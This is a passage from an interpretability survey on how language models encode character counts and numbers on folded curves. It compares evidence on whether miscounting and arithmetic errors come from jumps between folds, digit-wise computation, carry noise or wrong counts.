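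A further test weakens this apparently strong support for the curve-code view. The researchers copied only the three helix coordinates from the improved model into the original one. If scatter around the curve had caused most of the errors, this should have removed them. The average error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9, and a similar test on month arithmetic also had almost no effect. Training towards the helix must also have improved something else. In the original model, the errors were largest when the text had shown only a few earlier lines, so a poor estimate of the line width is one possible cause. Most errors were also close to the correct position.

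The curve seems necessary for the skill. Deleting the three main directions in Llama-3.1-8B sharply increased the error, while deleting three random ones had no effect. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer on wrapped text and found that the curve appeared when line breaks became accurate. Deleting the count directions had no effect early in training but did more damage as the curve formed.

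### Countdowns, brackets and indentation

Other tasks require a model to compare a position with a limit. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words. Three attention heads in layer 18 track the distance to the end. One is most active early in the sentence, one from the middle onwards, and one just before the end, so their ranges overlap like those of Haiku's boundary heads.

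The same heads operate when the model has to infer the length. Given two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third will have the same length. When the researchers replaced the vectors at the ends of the first two strings with vectors from shorter strings, the model predicted an earlier end for the third. The target lengths lie on one curve and the current positions on another. The curves line up where the position equals the target, and their cosines show ringing. The heads also respond near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study, so this is a less independent confirmation than the work of T-Tech or Todd and colleagues.

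Results for other ordered quantities are mixed. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examined four kinds in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B.

| Quantity | Range | Components for 90% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 1 |
| Table column | 0–8 | 1 |
| Table row | 0–14 | 1–4 |
| Indentation level | 0–5 | 2–3 |
| Size of a number (power of ten) | 0–8 | 4–5, in no clear order |

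When one component accounts for over 90% of the variance, the averages lie almost on a straight line, which has no folds. Bracket depth and table columns are therefore weak evidence for the curve picture, though Bassi and Tomar count both as successes. The bracket result is the weaker of the two because, in Gemma-2-2B, the vectors for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical and only depth 0 is clearly different. The probes' accuracy also fell from 99% on training data to between 53% and 57% on new data.

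The coding theory would predict the lack of folds for these quantities. Each has at most 15 values, so even half a great circle leaves more than 0.2 between neighbours, ten times the spacing available for 150 character counts. The size of a number is harder to explain. A linear probe can partly recover it, but the average vectors for different sizes form no ordered curve in any of the three models. So a model can represent an ordered quantity without placing it on a curve of this kind.

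### Ripples that come from word statistics

Ripples can also arise without any pressure for resolution. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found them in simple word embeddings, which assign each word a vector using only how often pairs of words appear near each other. How often two years appear together depends, to a good approximation, only on the gap between them, with closer years appearing together more often. They prove that this symmetry makes the vectors vary as sine waves along their principal components. The slowest waves produce the overall loop, and the faster ones produce the ripples.

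Their formulas show how the number of dimensions affects such a curve. Suppose the similarity of two words at positions u and v falls as exp(−|u − v|/s), where s is a constant. With enough dimensions, the inner products of the word vectors reproduce this similarity, so the squared distance is

d² = 2 − 2 exp(−|u − v|/s).

This rises steadily towards 2, so the full curve has no folds or ringing, which appear only when the embedding keeps a limited number of components. Each additional component has a smaller amplitude but a higher frequency, so it adds fine detail, and beyond the first few, each one adds about the same amount to the squared stretch. For small gaps, the squared distance in the full curve is proportional to the gap rather than to its square. This is the γ = 1 case of the smoothness condition in Ziv's limit, which also covers pulses with vertical edges.

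*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries. It derives circles and saddle-shaped curves for months and weekdays, and a spherical arrangement for objects in the night sky.

Ripples in the curves for years and months are therefore no evidence that training tuned those curves to resist noise. The argument applies less directly to character counts because no word stands for "42 characters into the line". There are no word pairs to count, so the attention heads have to build the curve from token lengths.

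Both accounts raise the question of how to measure distance on such a curve. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proposes that cosine similarity encodes how closely related two values are, through the shortest path along the curve. On a curve with ringing, two distant values can have a higher cosine similarity than two closer ones, so a single comparison across a fold gives the wrong distance. A researcher has to build up the path from many small steps instead.

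Uneven spacing may matter more than folds when models count larger quantities. Bai and Mehrotra's *Count Me If You Can* studied two models with about 30 billion parameters that count small numbers well and large ones badly. The average vectors for neighbouring high counts were 3 to 6 times closer together than those for neighbouring low counts. With equal noise, small errors would therefore contribute 9 to 36 times as much mean squared error at high counts. But a linear probe could still recover the count when the model's answer was wrong, so at least some mistakes happened after the count was in the vector.

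## Telling a jump between folds from other misreadings

A language model can miscount for several reasons, only some of which involve noise around a curve. The size of a single error rarely identifies the reason. An error of 60 characters could mean that noise moved the vector to another fold, or that the attention heads started counting in the wrong place. Researchers can learn more from the pattern across many errors and from how that pattern changes when they add noise.

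### Four ways to misread a count

| Misreading | What goes wrong | Pattern of errors | Effect of adding weak noise to the count vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Noise moves the vector along the correct stretch of curve | One cluster around zero | Typical error grows in proportion |
| Fold jump | Noise carries the vector to another fold | Separate clusters at the dips in the self-distance | Almost no jumps at first, then a steep rise |
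| Wrong count | The layers compute a wrong count and encode it accurately | Depends on what in the text caused it | Little change |
| Wrong output | Later layers give a wrong answer from a correct vector | Often favours particular answers | Little change |

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's errors in sentence length look like near misses. Dunefsky and colleagues found that nearly every sentence had exactly the right length when the target was below 11 words. For longer targets the errors grew slowly, and at 24 words the median error was still under 4 words. The median could be this small even if a few errors were very large, so only the full histogram could rule out fold jumps.

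A fold jump and a wrong count can leave the vector at the same wrong point on the curve. One way to tell them apart is to replace the words in the text with others of the same token lengths, which changes the noise but not the count. An error caused by a fold jump should then usually disappear, while a mistake in adding up the token lengths should remain.

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven chat models to count the items in the same 1,300 bracketed lists, which had 3 to 15 items each. On lists of common words, Qwen 2.5-32B counted every 10-item list correctly but only 5% of the 11-item lists, for which it tended to answer 12. When Llama 3.1-70B was wrong, its answer was almost always too low.

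Answering 12 for 11 is a near miss in size, but noise along a curve would affect 10 about as much as 11, and would turn 11 into 10 as often as into 12. When the models answered wrongly, a linear probe on the residual stream still recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of cases, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. When Ait Hou and colleagues made Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 2-27B write out the items before giving the total, both reached at least 98% accuracy.

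A successful probe shows only that the vector contains the count, because later layers may not read the count from the same directions. Even so, a researcher looking for fold jumps should first exclude errors where the count vector was still correct.

### Large errors in line breaking

On the ideal helix for Llama-3.1-8B, the distance between two points dips when their positions differ by about 151 characters, so fold jumps should cause a cluster of errors about that far from the correct position.

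In tests with lines of up to 300 characters, Todd and colleagues found a tail of line breaks that came at least 40, and sometimes more than 100, characters too early. Most of these errors are too small to be jumps of 151 characters. The prediction is also less reliable for long lines, because the vectors stop following the helix. The ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variance for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300.

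A wrong estimate of the line width is a more likely cause. When the text contained only one to three earlier lines, the average error in this estimate was 32.9 characters. Training the model on line breaks reduced the error to 6.8, so those few lines contained enough information for a much better estimate. With a wrong width estimate, the model could have the correct current count and still break the line far too early.

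### The @@ illusion

Gurnee and colleagues deliberately caused misreadings in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they called visual illusions. They started from the observation that some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one line break to the previous one, attend instead to the string @@ in git diffs, which list changes to computer code. The string is a delimiter in these diffs, so a sensible count might start from it rather than from the line break.

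The researchers then put @@ into ordinary prose without changing the line lengths. Before the insertion, Haiku gave a line break a probability of 0.79. The insertion disrupted this prediction, and the heads attended to @@ as well as the previous line break.

To test whether any odd string would have the same effect, they inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same positions. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the top prediction. The few with a large effect were mostly delimiters or code fragments, such as `>>` and `}};`.

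A fold jump could in principle explain the illusion. The inserted string would add an unusual component to the count vector and push it across the gap to another fold. But three findings point to a wrong count instead:

- The strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have a larger effect on the line break. A push across the gap would not have to involve these heads at all.
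- The disruptive strings resemble markers from which a count might start. Nothing in the shape of the curve would single out delimiters.
- The illusion also appeared when the researchers asked Haiku directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. Haiku tended to choose the one containing @@, unless the text after @@ was longer than the whole alternative.

The comparison task is the strongest evidence, because it suggests that Haiku measured the length from @@. The size of a fold jump depends on the curve, so it would not match the amount of text before the marker.

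Because the heads attended to both markers, their output was probably a mixture of two counts. A mixture of the vectors for 20 and 42 lies closest to a count between them if the curve bends gently, but it could lie closest to an unrelated count if the curve is tightly folded. A wrong input could therefore also cause a fold jump. Haiku's faint side bands suggest that its folds are too far apart for this to happen often.

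The researchers could test the explanation further by moving @@ ten characters later in the line. A count that started at @@ should then fall by ten, while the error from a fold jump should stay about the same size wherever @@ is.

### Errors at multiples of ten

Language models' arithmetic errors look more like fold jumps. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000. Most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had only one wrong digit. Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to 999, so the pattern doesn't come from writing the answer digit by digit.

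Levy and Geva argue that if a model held each number as a single value, its errors would form a bell curve around the right answer. This is true if the values lie on a straight line. On a folded curve, noise also produces clusters of errors at particular distances from the right answer.

Some language models represent numbers on a curve that could behave this way. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers below 100. The vector for a number a has one component that grows steadily with a and others that go round circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, a shape they call a generalised helix. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found similar sinusoidal patterns in six models from three families.

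The circles work like the rotating hands of the earlier curve. If each has radius 1, and the steady component is left out, the squared self-distance is

d(δ)² = 2 Σ [1 − cos(2πδ/T)], summed over T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The table applies the formula Q(d/2σ) to this curve at an illustrative noise level of σ = 0.2.

| Difference δ | Distance | Chance of preferring that number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 1×10⁻⁹ |
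| 2 | 2.24 | 1×10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | 0.62 | 6% |
| 20 | 1.18 | 0.16% |
| 50 | 2.00 | 3×10⁻⁷ |

The point for 42 is almost four times as far from the point for 43 as from the point for 52, so noise on this curve would often cause errors of 10 and almost never errors of 1. Larger numbers that differ by 100 have the same position on every circle, and only the steady component separates their points. The curve could therefore produce the errors at multiples of 10 and 100.

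However, the result depends on the sizes of the circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in GPT-J the components get larger as the period increases. If the period-100 circle were more than 3.7 times as large as the other three, numbers that differ by 10 would no longer be the easiest to confuse.

Their experiments also don't show that the folds cause mistakes, because the tests used only sums that the model could already do. They replaced a number's vector with the closest point on the fitted helix and measured how far this restored the right answer. The helix restored 86% as much as the original vector, compared with 37% for a polynomial curve with the same number of terms.

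*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that some arithmetic mistakes occur because the vectors of certain numbers deviate from the sinusoidal pattern, and that moving those vectors back into line improves accuracy. This result is consistent with both near misses and fold jumps. One model, OLMo 2 32B, didn't follow the sinusoidal pattern.

### The case for digit-by-digit computation

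A simpler explanation is that the model computes each digit separately and sometimes gets one wrong. A wrong tens digit changes the answer by a multiple of 10, even without a fold.

Levy and Geva support this with probes that look for a separate circle for each digit. The probes recovered every digit of a number with 91% accuracy in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Similar probes for most other number bases were less than about 20% accurate, and probing for a single circle for the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time.

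They also moved a number to the opposite point on one digit's circle, which should add 5 to that digit and leave the others alone. Llama 3 then gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A random replacement would succeed 0.1% of the time. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate groups of neurons that produce the units, tens and hundreds digits.

Levy and Geva tested Llama 3 on a task that involves no addition, asking which of two numbers was larger when they differed in only one digit. It was wrong for 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. If noise moved numbers along a straight line, the units pairs would be by far the hardest. Jumps of 10 would also reverse many units pairs, but could never reverse two numbers at least 100 apart. The digit explanation fits these results better than either alternative.

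A jump between folds can still look like a mistake in computing one digit, because a set of digit circles is itself a folded curve. On circles of radius 1, changing any one digit by 1 moves the point by 0.62, whether the digit stands for units, tens or hundreds. Noise in the vector would therefore cause errors of 1, 10 and 100 equally often. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to measure the noise as well as the errors.

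### Carry errors

Noise can produce large numerical errors without any jump between folds, as happens in longer sums. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes one digit at a time, and its wrong digits were mostly off by one, which the researchers attribute to a wrong carry from the columns to the right.

Their explanation uses the carry potential, Φ, which is the total of the columns to the right of the current one, measured in units of the current column. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ at the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry of 1.

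Suppose the model holds Φ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ before rounding. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the chance of a wrong carry is about

P = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ).

In the data, errors were most common where Φ was close to a whole number and least common halfway between two. The formula fitted best at σ ≈ 0.05, where it accounted for 80% of the variation in the error rate. At that noise level, it gives a 16% chance of error when Φ is 0.95 and 2.3% when Φ is 0.90.

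The formula resembles the one for a wrong fold, but half the gap between folds is replaced by the distance to the rounding boundary, which varies from one sum to the next. With three long random numbers, δ is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and the average chance of a wrong carry is about 0.8σ, or 4%. Doubling σ would double this chance, whereas on the number helix with equal circles, doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the chance of a jump of 10 from 0.2% to 12%.

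These carry errors are therefore small errors in Φ that rounding turns into large errors in the answer. For example, a carry that is wrong by 1 in the hundreds column changes the answer by 100. The errors' dependence on Φ is also evidence against fold jumps as their cause, because on the ideal helix a number's distance from its neighbouring folds doesn't depend on how close the sum came to a carry.

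Wen and colleagues also built a corrector that combines two probes, one for the carry and one for the column total. It got 86.7% of digits right. Accuracy rose to 96.0% when it was given the true carry, but only to 90.5% when it was given the true column total, so the carry was the weaker part of the calculation.

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested whether carry mistakes occur independently. It selected sums with 15 of what it calls close carries, and counted how many each model got right before its first failure. The results often matched what would happen if each close carry failed independently with the same probability. With a 5% chance of failure, for example, a model would get all 15 right 46% of the time. New noise at each column would produce this pattern, but so would other causes that act on one column at a time.

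Llama-3.1-8B's errors in month arithmetic seem to come from the calculation. Todd and colleagues asked it questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with offsets of up to 95 months, and it answered only 36.3% correctly. They made a fine-tuned version with cleaner representations and copied its coordinates for the starting month and the offset into the original model, but this raised accuracy only to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most raised it to 68.9%.

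Those directions mainly encoded the sum of the month number and the offset. Using only the average vector for each sum still gave 60.5% accuracy. This suggests that the original model often computed the sum badly. The evidence is not conclusive, because the copying took place in layer 18 of 32, by which point the model may already have used the noisy inputs.

### Multiplication and parity

Multiplication produces a different pattern. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplication problems. For Qwen3.5-2B, the carry formula fitted the error rates worse than a flat line did.

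The model's wrong digits usually had the right parity, with an even digit replaced by another even digit or an odd digit by another odd one. This was true of 92.7% of its 3,542 wrong tens digits. A wrong digit chosen at random would have the right parity 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits do. But in the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, most errors were off by one.

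A misread digit in one of the factors would not explain the effect. If the model misreads a digit by 1, the column total changes by the digit that multiplies it. Four of the nine non-zero digits are even, so the total would keep its parity only about 44% of the time.

Circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 could explain why 92.7% of the wrong tens digits were off by an even number. If each circle has radius 1, digits that differ by an even number are 2.24 apart, while digits that differ by 1 are 2.40 apart. About 21% of the tens digits were wrong. At the noise level that gives this error rate, adding up the chances of confusing each pair of digits gives about 66% of errors off by an even number. Reaching 92.7% would require the period-2 circle to be about 1.6 times as large as each of the others. This is possible, but in GPT-J the period-2 circle is the smallest. Measuring the circles in Qwen3.5-2B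 would test the explanation directly.

The effect is also far from universal.

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Problems correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Llama's tokens can hold three digits, so a period of 2 in a token's value protects only its last digit, and protecting the tens digit would take a period of 20. But the effect was also absent when Bolton and colleagues put spaces between the digits to give each its own token, and Gemma already gives each digit its own token.

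They suggest that Llama and Gemma may be too inaccurate to show the effect, with many of their answers close to guesses. However, low accuracy didn't remove the effect in Qwen3.5-2B. It got only 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers right, yet 91% of its wrong hundreds digits had the right parity.

### An experiment that would decide

To establish that fold jumps cause errors in a model, a researcher would have to predict the errors from the curve and the noise, then change the noise and check the prediction again. Five steps would do this:

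1. Average the residual stream over many texts for each count, and compute the distance between every pair of averages. The dips show where fold jumps should land.
2. Measure how individual vectors scatter around their averages. Texts made of tokens close to the average length are best, because the heads should miscount them less.
3. Use the distances and the scatter to predict a histogram of errors, and compare it with the model's errors on new texts. Make rival predictions from misread digits and favoured answers.
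4. Add noise of known strength at the same layer. Add it along the curve, then across the curve towards the nearest fold, then across the curve in other directions.
5. Repeat the test at several strengths.

The scatter is probably stronger in some directions than others, so the second step should record its covariance matrix Σ. If Δ is the vector from the correct average to a wrong one, a nearest-point decoder prefers the wrong one with probability

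P = Q(‖Δ‖² / (2√(ΔᵀΣΔ))).

When the noise is equal in every direction, this reduces to Q(d/2σ).

If fold jumps cause the errors, noise along the curve should only widen the cluster of errors around zero. Noise towards the nearest fold should have little effect until it is often large enough to reach halfway there. Beyond that, it should produce errors at the predicted distance. Noise across the curve in directions with no fold nearby should do very little. Wrong counts and wrong outputs should remain whatever the direction of the noise.

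Errors on numbers need a stricter test, because misread digits and fold jumps can be off by the same amounts. For these errors, the fold-jump prediction has to match how often they occur and how steeply they increase with noise. Moving each vector back to the average vector for its true value should also remove the fold jumps, but not the mistakes that later layers make.

No published study appears to have carried out the whole experiment, but Kantamneni and Tegmark did the first step for numbers. They compared all pairs of number vectors in GPT-J and found that the distances rise and fall periodically.

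Two studies have compared movement along a curve with movement straight across it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moved a model's vector from the average for one weekday to the average for another in 50 steps. The outputs changed as the model's normal outputs do when the vector followed the curve, but moved far from anything the unmodified model produced when it followed the straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found a similar difference when it shifted the distribution of numbers a model was predicting.

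These results are compatible with fold jumps but don't establish them. A decoder that reports probabilities should split them between two distant values when the input is halfway between two folds, and that would also look unlike a normal output. Neither test used random noise to predict how often errors occur.

Wen and colleagues came closest. They fitted a noise level to the errors, then pushed vectors from one carry state towards the next. The output changed after pushes of about 0.1 to 0.3 for vectors that had already produced wrong digits, and about 0.5 for vectors well inside a state. This is consistent with a decision boundary between the states. But they estimated the noise level from the errors rather than from the scatter of the vectors, so they didn't predict the error rate independently. They also pushed the vectors in the last layer, just before the model turns them into scores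 for each digit. A large enough push towards another digit there would change the output even without a folded curve.
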